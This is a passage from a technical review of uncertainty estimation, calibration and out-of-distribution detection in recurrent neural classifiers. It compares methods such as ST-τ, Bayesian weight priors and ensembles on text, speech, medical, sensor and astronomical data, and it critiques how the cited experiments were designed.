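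4. replaces the hidden state with the average of the learned states under these weights.

Without noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1. The first state gets 98% of the weight at τ = 0.25 but only 42% at τ = 4. The network learns τ during training, along with its other parameters. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, τ acts at every word, so it can change the predicted class and how inputs rank by confidence.

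To estimate uncertainty, the program processes the same text several times and averages the class probabilities. Suppose one learned state leads to "negative" with 98% confidence and another leads to "positive" with 98% confidence. If the first state scores only 0.2 points higher for a caption, adding Gumbel noise, the usual noise for sampling among options, means it is selected in 55% of runs. At a low temperature, the average probability of "negative" is then also about 55%. If the first state scores 5 points higher, it is selected in more than 99% of runs and the average stays at about 97%.

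ST-τ's final state is always a blend of learned states, so an unfamiliar text cannot produce a final state that looks unfamiliar. ST-τ can detect such a text only if the transitions between states are uncertain. This may happen often with captions, but the design does not guarantee it.

### What better calibration cost

Wang and colleagues' heartbeat data give the clearest case of a weight prior that improves calibration but reduces accuracy. In classifying recordings of single heartbeats, an LSTM with Bayes by Backprop had a lower ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than a plain LSTM, at 0.54 rather than 0.78 percentage points, but its error rate was 4.69% rather than 1.40%. It made 329 more mistakes per 10,000 heartbeats, while reducing an ECE that was already below one point by about a quarter of a point.

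The two results do not conflict, because the ECE does not penalise a classifier for being wrong more often than its rival.

For detection, they trained the networks on IMDB film reviews and used confidence to pick out customer reviews:

| Method | What differs between predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Nothing, one prediction | 0.773 |
| LSTM with Bayes by Backprop | Weights | 0.720 |
| ST-τ | State transitions | 0.845 |
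| Ensemble of LSTMs | Separately trained networks | 0.844 |

With the weight prior, calibration was better but detection was worse than with a plain LSTM. ST-τ matched the ensemble using a single trained network. It still has to process each text several times, so it saves training time and storage but not necessarily computation when classifying.

### Problems with the test

The unfamiliar sets contain only 500 and 1,000 reviews. With 500 unfamiliar reviews, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01 from the choice of reviews alone. The 0.001 gap between ST-τ and the ensemble is well within that error, but the 0.072 gap between ST-τ and the plain LSTM is too large to come from the choice of reviews. Retraining the same network from a different random start would add further variation.

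A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues chose settings by validation error for the calibration experiments, but by AUROC and AUPR for the detection experiments. An operator can deploy only one network, so if the published figures come from different settings, its calibration and detection may both fall short of them. Choosing by detection score also requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which ST-τ is otherwise meant to work without. It can also inflate the score. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the ten scores will be about 0.015 too high on average.

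An appendix weakens the case for ST-τ's calibration. After temperature scaling was applied to all methods, ST-τ had the highest ECE on heartbeats. Because temperature scaling is so easy to apply, a fair comparison of calibration should apply it to every method first. Other plots in the appendix vary the dropout rate, the number of learned states and whether τ is learned or fixed. Varying the dropout rate is important because a badly chosen rate makes a dropout network easy to outperform.

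The customer reviews raise a different difficulty. Like the restaurant reviews in earlier tests, they have correct labels. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives both accuracy and detection for six such pairs of review collections. The classifier is RoBERTa, a transformer, and SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC of confidence |
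|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp (businesses) | +0.6 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | Yelp | −0.1 | 0.671 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | −1.8 | 0.662 |
| Yelp | IMDB | −5.0 | 0.618 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | −6.3 | 0.826 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | 0.859 |

Confidence separated the collections well only where accuracy had dropped by more than six points. Where the classifier was as accurate on the new reviews as on the old ones, the AUROC was much closer to chance, as it should be for a well-calibrated classifier. ST-τ's 0.845 on customer reviews could mean that it misclassifies many of them with suitably low confidence, or that its confidence is needlessly low on reviews it classifies correctly, and we would need its accuracy on them to tell which.

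Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count model to tell the collections apart, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all six pairs, so the collections are easy to distinguish by vocabulary. The classifier's confidence would be a poor choice if the only goal were to detect reviews from a different collection. In the same experiments, a language model fine-tuned on the familiar reviews did better than confidence on all six pairs, with AUROCs from 0.779 to 0.989.

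On news articles from unseen topics, where no answer can be right, the result was reversed, and confidence had a higher AUROC (0.789) than the language model (0.602). A test that mixes new topics with new styles can therefore favour either method, depending on the proportions of each.

Arora and colleagues leave out pairs in which the unfamiliar text comes from a different task, because users usually know what a classifier is for. On that view, testing a film-review classifier on image captions is artificial. The test is more realistic when another program selects the inputs and nobody checks them.

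### A second comparison of the same methods

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested ST-τ, Bayes by Backprop, dropout and ensembles independently, all with LSTMs, along with several pretrained transformers. They used three languages and tasks:

- English: sort voice commands by intent, with commands outside every known intent as the unfamiliar inputs.
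- Danish: find names in news text, with tweets as the unfamiliar inputs.
- Finnish: tag parts of speech, with hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry as the unfamiliar inputs.

The LSTM ensembles performed well on the tasks themselves, sometimes matching or beating the transformers. The LSTMs that used dropout, Bayes by Backprop or ST-τ tended to do worse. On Danish, only the transformers detected unfamiliar text visibly better than chance.

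The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a comparison using the same measures. On the English commands, the Bayesian LSTM had an accuracy of 59% and an AUROC of 0.86, while the ensemble had an accuracy of 81% and an AUROC of 0.92, so the weight prior gave no advantage here. The accuracy of the Bayesian LSTM varied by about six points between runs, and Ulmer and colleagues had to omit some English models because training did not converge. Results from a badly trained network are weak evidence about its prior, although the difficulty of training, which Ovadia and colleagues had also encountered, is itself a drawback of the method.

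ST-τ had an AUROC of 0.54 on Danish and 0.62 on Finnish, well below the 0.845 on customer reviews. The Danish figure is based on only 109 unfamiliar texts, so its standard error is about 0.03 and the result is consistent with guessing. ST-τ's 92% accuracy on Danish is misleading because most words are not names, so a tagger can label nearly all of them correctly while missing most of the names. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.12.

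The Finnish result is more informative because the unfamiliar texts have correct labels. ST-τ's accuracy fell from 76% on familiar text to 71% on unfamiliar text, and its ECE was 0.06 on both. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text was low, at 0.62, but there is little need to flag text that lowers the tagger's accuracy by only five points.

Calibration measures can also hide a lack of precision. Ulmer and colleagues counted how many classes it takes for a network's probabilities to add up to 95%, and how often the correct class is among them. It almost always was, but many of the LSTMs achieved this by spreading probability over many classes. In the thesis's English results, the Bayesian LSTM needed 42 classes on average and the ensemble about four, yet they included the correct intent about equally often, in 88% and 87% of cases.

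Ulmer and colleagues also found that more training data sometimes made uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text worse. In the individual sequences they examined, most of the total uncertainty was aleatoric, and sampled predictions disagreed little. Both findings are relevant to sampling methods in general.

### Weights that vary together

Bayes by Backprop usually draws each weight independently of the others. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the draws depend on one another. They write each weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, as a product of two narrower matrices:

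W = A Bᵀ, so that W_ij = Σ_k A_ik × B_jk

A has m rows and r columns, and B has n rows and r columns. The rank r limits how varied the rows of W can be. The program learns a mean and a spread for every entry of A and B, draws both matrices and multiplies them. The prior also covers the entries of A and B, and is a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution like that of Fortunato and colleagues.

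A full 64 by 256 recurrent matrix has 16,384 weights. At rank 20, A and B together have 6,400. The saving nearly disappears for narrow matrices. With 15 inputs and 256 columns, rank 14 needs 3,794 entries instead of 3,840.

Drawing a larger value of A_ik changes the whole i-th row of W in proportion to the k-th column of B, which can make the sampled networks disagree more. Suppose 64 weights feed one gate, every input is 1, and each weight shifts by 0.05. If the directions are random and independent, the total shift is typically 0.05 × √64 = 0.4. If all the weights shift in the same direction, it is 3.2, which is enough to open or close the gate. Experiments are needed to determine whether the learned correlations produce more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

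Toure and Stephens tested an LSTM on regression, not classification. It reads 24 hours of weather and air-quality measurements from Beijing and predicts the concentration of fine particles in the next hour. Data from Guangzhou, which has a subtropical climate, serve as the unfamiliar inputs, and the detector uses the spread of the predictions. As in the tests of BARNN, the ECE is a version for numerical predictions. The results are averages over four runs:

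| Method | Average error | ECE | True values inside the 95% interval | AUROC for Guangzhou | Average error after dropping the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, full rank | 10.55 | 0.111 | 78.8% | 0.492 | 8.82 |
| Bayes by Backprop, low rank | 10.63 | 0.114 | 79.0% | 0.710 | 8.71 |
| Ensemble of five | 10.45 | 0.317 | 31.0% | 0.730 | 9.21 |

The full-rank Bayesian LSTM had the best ECE but could not detect that the Guangzhou data came from a new source. Its uncertainty was still a good guide to its likely errors on Beijing data, since dropping its least certain forecasts reduced the average error almost as much as with the low-rank version. Identifying difficult familiar inputs and detecting a new source are evidently separate abilities.

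The low-rank version improved detection from chance to an AUROC of 0.710 with almost no increase in forecasting error or ECE, and it used about a third of the parameters. This was the best result for a weight prior on a recurrent network in this group of experiments. But none of the networks was really well calibrated by the standard that a 95% interval should contain 95% of the true values. The intervals from SWAG, another approximate Bayesian method, contained 97.3%, but they were very wide, and its AUROC was only 0.585.

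The 31% figure may also make the ensemble look worse than it is. Intervals based on typical past errors would contain most of the true values, so such a low share suggests that the ensemble's intervals mainly reflected disagreement between its five members and accounted for very little of the ordinary noise in the data. This is less of a problem for classifiers, because each member's class probabilities already allow for noise. The ensemble's poor ECE here is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of recurrent classifiers.

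The choice of settings is again a concern, because Toure and Stephens chose the ranks using plots of the detection score against calibration and forecasting error. The low-rank LSTM's results therefore benefited from some information about unfamiliar data. Their AUPR of 0.861 for detecting Guangzhou is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would score about 0.76 with 20,050 unfamiliar examples and 6,260 familiar ones. The full-rank version had an AUPR of 0.743.

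### How strongly to enforce the prior

Both Bayesian versions minimise the prediction loss plus β times a penalty for distance from the prior. If the loss is an average over N training examples, β = 1/N corresponds to Bayes' rule. For the LSTM, Toure and Stephens used 0.09/N. This gives the penalty 9% of its weight under Bayes' rule, which is equivalent to counting each training example about eleven times, much as in a cold posterior.

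A simplified case shows what this does to the spread of a weight. Let s² be the prior variance, D the precision with which the training data determine the weight, and λ the penalty's weight relative to Bayes' rule, here 0.09. If the loss is approximately quadratic and the weights are independent, the learned variance is

1 / (1/s² + D/λ)

| Penalty relative to Bayes' rule | Variance if D = 9 | Variance if D = 0 |
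|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

The prior variance is 1 in all three rows. A weaker penalty makes the sampled networks more alike in the weights that the training data constrain. It has no effect on weights that the networks never use on the training data. An unfamiliar text that relies on these unused weights would produce disagreement under any penalty, but a text that uses the same weights as film reviews produces less disagreement as the penalty gets weaker.

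Toure and Stephens describe the same trade-off in practice. A stronger penalty generally improves detection, because it keeps the posterior from collapsing to a single network, but it can reduce accuracy on familiar data. A weaker penalty lets the network fit the training data closely, which risks overconfidence. They increased the penalty's weight, β, gradually from zero at the start of training, because the full penalty could otherwise stop an LSTM or a transformer from learning at all. They chose the final value of β by validation performance and do not claim it is optimal.

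The same prior with a different β gives a different posterior, which complicates any claim that a particular prior works or fails. Two experiments that use identical priors may in effect be testing different ones. Calibrating the weight prior for a recurrent classifier means choosing both its spread and β, and choosing β for good detection again requires unfamiliar examples.

### A trade-off that depends on the task

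Toure and Stephens repeated the comparison with a feed-forward network that predicts deaths in intensive care and a transformer that classifies film reviews. In each cell, the first number measures the quality of predictions on familiar data (log loss for the two classifiers, ECE for the LSTM, lower is better) and the second is the AUROC for detection:

| Familiar data; unfamiliar data | Full rank | Low rank | Ensemble of five |
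|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in intensive care; newborns | 0.401; 0.770 | 0.433; 0.802 | 0.300; 0.738 |
| Film reviews; news | 0.552; 0.622 | 0.527; 0.640 | 0.434; 0.657 |
| Beijing; Guangzhou (LSTM) | 0.111; 0.492 | 0.114; 0.710 | 0.317; 0.730 |

On the patient data, the low-rank network was better at detection than the ensemble but worse on familiar data. On the reviews it was worse on both, and on air quality it was better calibrated but slightly worse at detection. Toure and Stephens hypothesise that limiting the rank preserves broader uncertainty but makes predictions less sharp, and that the task determines which measures benefit. They note that some of the differences are within the variation between runs. D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation and good detection can require different priors, which gives reason to expect a conflict in some tasks but does not predict which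 ones.

The newborns are also a weak test because the network's inputs include the patient's age, so a rule that flags every patient under one year old would separate them perfectly from adults. The best of the three AUROCs, 0.802, is far below the 1.0 that this rule would achieve. A detector that does well on such a test may still be useful for less obvious cases, which the test does not include.

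On film reviews, combining the two approaches in an ensemble of five low-rank Bayesian transformers gave the best AUROC (0.731) and ECE (0.054). A single low-rank network averaged an AUROC of 0.638 and an ECE of 0.166, and an ordinary ensemble averaged 0.658 and 0.066. The combination's accuracy was 81.4%, about one point below the ordinary ensemble's. Its figures come from one run and the others from four, and Toure and Stephens did not try the combination on an LSTM.

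### When better detection is worth lower accuracy

Whether an operator should accept lower accuracy for better detection depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose two classifiers each have a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, and a person checks everything flagged. Model A is right on 98% of familiar inputs, and its detector flags 30% of unfamiliar ones. Model B is right on 95%, and its detector flags 60%. Suppose also that every answer to an unfamiliar input is wrong and, for now, that flags on familiar inputs are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

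If q is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the share of all inputs that end in an accepted error is

A: (1 − q) × 0.95 × 0.02 + q × 0.70

B: (1 − q) × 0.95 × 0.05 + q × 0.40

The two are equal when 0.0285 × (1 − q) = 0.30 × q, which gives q = 0.087. Model B is better only if more than about 8.7% of inputs are unfamiliar. For 10,000 inputs:

| Unfamiliar share | Accepted errors, model A | Accepted errors, model B |
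|---|---|---|
| 1% | 258 | 510 |
| 5% | 531 | 651 |
| 20% | 1,552 | 1,180 |

Model B would do far better on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but it would make about twice as many errors in a service that receives one stray caption per hundred reviews.

The break-even share depends on the assumptions. Detectors usually flag some errors on familiar inputs, since confidence tends to be lower on wrong answers. If both detectors flag 40% of these errors while still flagging 5% of all familiar inputs, model B's lower accuracy matters less and the break-even share falls to 5.7%. If an accepted error on an unfamiliar input does five times as much harm as one on a familiar input, the original break-even share falls from 8.7% to 1.9%.

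The break-even share rises steeply if the unfamiliar inputs have correct labels. Suppose they are restaurant reviews and both models classify 80% of them correctly. Model B's extra flags then prevent far fewer errors, and the break-even share is 32%. Most of those flags would send correct answers to a person for checking.

On the heartbeat recordings, the Bayesian LSTM's error rate was 3.29 percentage points higher than the plain LSTM's. By the same calculation, even if the Bayesian LSTM flagged every unfamiliar recording and the plain one flagged none, the Bayesian LSTM would do better overall only if more than 3% of recordings were unfamiliar.

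For the film reviews, AUROC can be roughly converted to the share of texts flagged if the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for familiar and unfamiliar texts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the plain LSTM would then flag 28% of unfamiliar texts, the Bayesian LSTM 21% and ST-τ 42%. If 10% of the texts were unfamiliar and had no correct label, ST-τ's error rate on familiar reviews could be up to 1.6 percentage points higher than the plain LSTM's without ST-τ making more errors overall. If only 1% were unfamiliar, that margin would shrink to 0.15 points.

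## Evidence from speech, medical and sensor data

The break-even share depends on how many unfamiliar inputs a classifier receives. Benchmark designers choose that number, so a benchmark cannot show what it would be in actual use. There, unfamiliar inputs come from new speakers, another hospital's patients, a different sensor or a class missing from the training data. Data from such settings show how large these shifts are and whether a remedy handles them, but rarely why it worked or failed, because several things change at once.

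Suppose that 10% of patients died in the hospital that supplied the training data, and that 16% die in a new hospital. Perhaps the new hospital admits more of the severe cases, which is a change of class prior. Or perhaps its patients have the same records but an unrecorded condition kills some of those who would otherwise have survived. The right correction differs:

| Predicted risk of death | Correct risk if only the class prior changed | Correct risk with the unrecorded condition |
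|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 63% | 53% |

The death rate is 16% in both cases, so we can't use it to choose the correction. The speech, medical and sensor studies below used recorded or simulated data, and none tested an adjusted prior in a live system.

### Why speech recognisers divided by the class prior

Some speech recognisers of the 1990s changed the class prior of an RNN at every time step. In these hybrid systems, the RNN processed the sound in short frames and gave each phone (a basic speech sound, such as "z" or "ah") a probability. A hidden Markov model then searched for the most probable words, using a pronunciation dictionary and a language model, which gives the probability of each word sequence.

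Both parts contain assumptions about how common each phone is. The RNN learns the phone proportions of its training data, while the dictionary and language model imply which phones to expect at each point. Multiplying the two would count the phone prior twice. The recogniser therefore scores phone q_n at frame n as

P(q_n | x_1, …, x_n) × P(q_n | q_(n−1), words) / P(q_n)

This is the prior correction of Saerens and colleagues, with the word model's predictions as the new prior. Suppose the RNN gives "n" a probability of 0.60 and the rare "zh" 0.05, and that these phones make up 8% and 0.1% of the training data. Dividing each probability by the phone's share of the training data gives 7.5 for "n" and 50 for "zh". The sound is therefore stronger evidence for "zh" than for "n", and a candidate word with "zh" at this point, such as "usual", gets a high score.

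*Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition* (Williams and Renals, 1997) describes a second use for the division. A traditional recogniser computes p(x | words) and ignores p(x), so its scores are not comparable between recordings. To use them as confidence scores, engineers added a "garbage" model of speech and noise in general. The hybrid's ratio equals p(x | q)/p(x), which is comparable between recordings without an extra model. However, a sound unlike anything in the training data can still get a high score.

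### Confidence in recognised words

The scores that find the right words need not be the best guide to whether they are right. Williams and Renals, in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates* (1999), compared the RNN's probabilities with and without the division. For a phone q that lasts D frames, the undivided confidence is

C = (1/D) × Σ_n log P(q | x_1, …, x_n)

and the divided version is C − log P(q). For words, they averaged over the phones. The AUROC below compares correct outputs with incorrect ones, so it measures the detection of errors and not of unfamiliar inputs.

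| Output | Recordings | Undivided | Divided by class prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Business news, read aloud | 0.694 | 0.669 |
| Words | Broadcast news | 0.750 | 0.744 |
| Phones, found with dictionary and language model | Business news | 0.791 | 0.729 |
| Phones, found with dictionary and language model | Broadcast news | 0.839 | 0.817 |
| Phones, found without them | Business news | 0.838 | 0.706 |
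| Phones, found without them | Broadcast news | 0.847 | 0.740 |

Dividing by the class prior made confidence worse in all six comparisons, though only slightly for words in broadcast news. The arithmetic suggests why. With the proportions above, a "zh" with a probability of only 10% has a divided score of log(0.1/0.001), or 4.6, while an "n" with 99% scores 2.5. The doubtful rare phone looks more reliable than the almost certain common one. A class prior that suits the search for words can therefore be the wrong one for judging them. (The business-news system used only recurrent networks. The broadcast system also included a feed-forward one.)

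Even the better measure had limited practical value. Williams and Renals counted two kinds of mistake, rejecting a correct word and accepting a wrong one. On business news, where 15.4% of the words were wrong, rejecting words by any of their measures increased total mistakes. On broadcast news, rejecting the 10.2% of words with the lowest undivided confidence reduced the total by 11.6%. A balanced test set can hide this problem, as in their earlier test. With equal numbers of right and wrong words, using the best measure, a count of competing words, led to mistakes on 27%, compared with 50% from guessing. But only 16% of the recogniser's words were wrong, so accepting every word would have led to mistakes on 16%.

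Williams and Renals wanted to use low confidence to detect words missing from the dictionary and non-speech sounds, but they did not score either group separately. In one example, the system recognised "Bedouin", which was missing from the dictionary, as "better one", with an average log-probability of −1.35. It recognised "funds" correctly but with a lower score, −1.53, because the dictionary pronunciation included a "d" that the speaker left out. Any threshold that rejects "better one" would therefore also reject "funds".

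The phone scores contain more information than the word average. In "better one", a single wrong vowel scored −5.67, a probability of about 0.3%, but the other seven phones fit well and raised the average. Flagging the worst phone would catch this error, and probably also the one in "funds", whose missing sounds scored −4.56 and −3.67.

Williams and Renals think rejection helped on broadcast news because of music and noise, which fit every phone badly, whereas unknown words reduce confidence only slightly. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of music and noise, because the broadcasts also contain more spontaneous speech and narrow-band channels, and the recogniser was different.

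New speakers are another common shift. In *Speaker-Adapted Confidence Measures for ASR using Deep Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Del-Agua, Giménez and colleagues use separate recurrent classifiers to estimate confidence in a speech recogniser's output. They report that adapting such a classifier to the speaker significantly improves its estimates. This adaptation requires data from the new speaker, just as fitting a temperature on unfamiliar inputs requires some of those inputs.

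### Networks that agree on average but not on patients

A medical classifier that is well calibrated on average can still give an individual patient an arbitrary prediction. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 LSTMs to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 patients from one hospital. The networks differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things.

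The networks performed almost identically on the usual measures, with a mean AUROC of 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) for predicting death and a mean ECE of 0.016. For some patients, however, the highest and lowest predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. When Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's decision threshold to catch 70% of deaths, some networks still predicted death for certain patients while others did not.

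The 57.5-point gap is partly due to the number of networks, because the highest and lowest predictions tend to move further apart as networks are added. If the predictions for a patient are roughly normally distributed, the extremes of 200 networks lie about 5.5 standard deviations apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. Five networks would typically show a gap of about 24 points, which is still large for a difference that depends only on the seed.

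Dusenberry and colleagues then trained Bayesian LSTMs, with a normal prior centred on zero for some or all of the weights. They tuned the prior's spread separately for each version. One version applied the prior only to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words, drugs and other entries in the record. The table gives results on MIMIC-III test patients, with 200 draws from each Bayesian network:

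| Model | AUROC | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 200 ordinary LSTMs | 0.864 | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| Prior on embeddings | 0.861 | 0.206 | 0.016 |
| Prior on output layer | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.024 |
| Prior on hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.210 | 0.017 |
| Prior on recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Prior on all weights | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.018 |

The weight priors did not improve calibration, which was already good. The advantage of the embedding prior was that one network with 7.2 million parameters performed about as well as 200 networks with 6.2 million each. The single network's predictions also varied in a similar way to those of the 200 networks for the four patients whose distributions Dusenberry and colleagues plotted. A prior on the output layer alone did worst on log loss and ECE.

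The results for the recurrent weights are harder to interpret because tuning selected only 16 LSTM units for both versions with random recurrent weights, and 1,024 for all the others. The slightly lower AUROC could come from the prior or from the smaller network. Ovadia and colleagues also found such LSTMs difficult to train, so tuning may have selected the smaller size because it trained reliably.

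On a second collection, eICU, which covers intensive-care units across the United States, the test results are weak evidence for weight priors. The model with a prior on all weights had a log loss of 0.154 on test patients, against 0.244 for the ensemble. But the ensemble's test figure looks odd, because its log loss on validation patients was 0.144 while its AUROC was almost the same on both sets. On the validation patients, four of the five Bayesian versions had a higher log loss than the ensemble.

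The embeddings show a weight prior working as the theory predicts. After training, words that appeared tens of thousands of times in the clinical notes, such as "the", had narrow distributions, while rare words such as "parvus", which appeared 132 times, had much wider ones. A note full of rare words should therefore make the sampled networks disagree more. This effect cannot help with words outside the vocabulary if they all share one well-trained "unknown" vector.

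It is still unclear whether disagreement rises for unfamiliar patients. Dusenberry and colleagues split each collection at random into training, validation and test sets, and never trained on one collection and tested on the other. Within MIMIC-III, disagreement increased with age, but the death rate did too, which may explain the increase because predictions near zero have little room to vary. Networks that predicted deaths better among men tended to predict them worse among women, with a correlation of −0.44. The choice of random seed can therefore disadvantage one group without changing the overall score.

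### New people wearing the sensor

Al Haddad, Wang and Mielle (2025), in *UAC*, tested classifiers on people who were absent from the training data. The classifiers use motion-sensor data to recognise activities such as walking, eating and typing. The networks are convolutional, not recurrent, so the results apply to recurrent classifiers only by analogy. The largest dataset covers 18 activities recorded from 51 people wearing smartwatches. All the activities were in the training data, so every recording has a correct label and calibration is the right thing to measure.

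Each method classifies several short windows of a recording and combines the predictions. Al Haddad and colleagues' own method also learns how much random noise to add to the logits and averages the class probabilities over 100 draws. The entropy penalty in the table trains the network to be less certain when it is wrong.

| Method | New people: accuracy; ECE | Familiar people: accuracy; ECE |
|---|---|---|
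| Temperature scaling | 64%; 0.157 | 78%; 0.127 |
| Entropy penalty on errors | 58%; 0.164 | 82%; 0.132 |
| Bayesian last layer | 64%; 0.544 | 89%; 0.716 |
| Learned noise | 75%; 0.103 | 98%; 0.057 |

With temperature scaling, accuracy was 14 points lower on new people than on familiar ones, but the ECE was only 0.03 higher. That difference is uncertain because each test covered only about ten new people and the ECE varied by about 0.05 between runs. New people may differ in build, how they move and how they wear the watch, and the data don't separate these causes.

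The Bayesian last layer has an ECE of 0.716 on familiar people, mostly from underconfidence. Its accuracy is 89%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of that error. The way the windows are combined may have caused much of the underconfidence. Al Haddad and colleagues multiply each window's class probabilities by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 as their entropy rises, then divide the sum by the number of windows. The published formula does not rescale the results to sum to one. If a network gives one of 18 activities a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly, the weight is 0.27, so the final confidence is only 13.5%. Unless the software corrects for this, the formula further lowers the confidence of predictions that were already cautious, and the comparison is weak evidence about weight priors.

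### Astronomical objects from unseen classes

*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) tests a recurrent classifier under a harsher shift. The classifier identifies types of astronomical object from changes in their brightness over time. Six stacks of bidirectional GRUs each process one colour band, and further layers combine their outputs with data such as the object's position. The data are simulated. The training set has about 8,000 labelled objects, mostly nearby. The 25,000 test objects include fainter and more distant ones and some from classes absent from training, and the class proportions also differ. Accuracy was 70.6% on training objects and 30.4% on test objects.

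Lee and Kim correct the network's confidence with a Gaussian process that predicts the gap between that confidence and the network's correctness, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One version uses features from a single layer, and the other combines features from all five GRU layers.

| Correction | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.268 | 0.776 | 2.18 |
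| One temperature (1.53) | 0.225 | 0.770 | 1.96 |
| Gaussian process, one layer | 0.256 to 0.272 | 0.664 to 0.748 | 2.19 to 2.22 |
| Gaussian process, all layers | 0.165 | 0.989 | 2.13 |

The five-layer version reduced the ECE most, by more than a third, but temperature scaling had the better log loss. The five-layer version also raised the largest gap to almost 99 points. Lee and Kim attribute this rise to unseen and under-represented classes, and warn that a single extreme bin can dominate this measure. They give no score for detecting the unseen classes.

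The Gaussian process's prior for the correction has a mean of zero, so its predicted correction returns to zero far from the data used to fit it, leaving overconfident predictions there uncorrected. If the network gives an object of an unseen type 95% confidence, and the object's features are unlike any in those data, the "corrected" confidence is still about 95%. This could explain why the one-layer versions hardly helped. The five-layer version adds a separate term for the confidence itself, so it can still correct an overconfident prediction when the features are unfamiliar. Lee and Kim did not test this explanation.

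They also did not try changing the class prior, although the class proportions differ between training and test objects. Changing it could correct only part of the problem, since distance affects how the objects in each class look and a prior over the known classes assigns no probability to a new one. Because the objects are simulated, researchers could vary the proportions, distances and unseen classes one at a time and measure how much each contributes to the overconfidence, which is seldom possible with hospital records or speech recordings.
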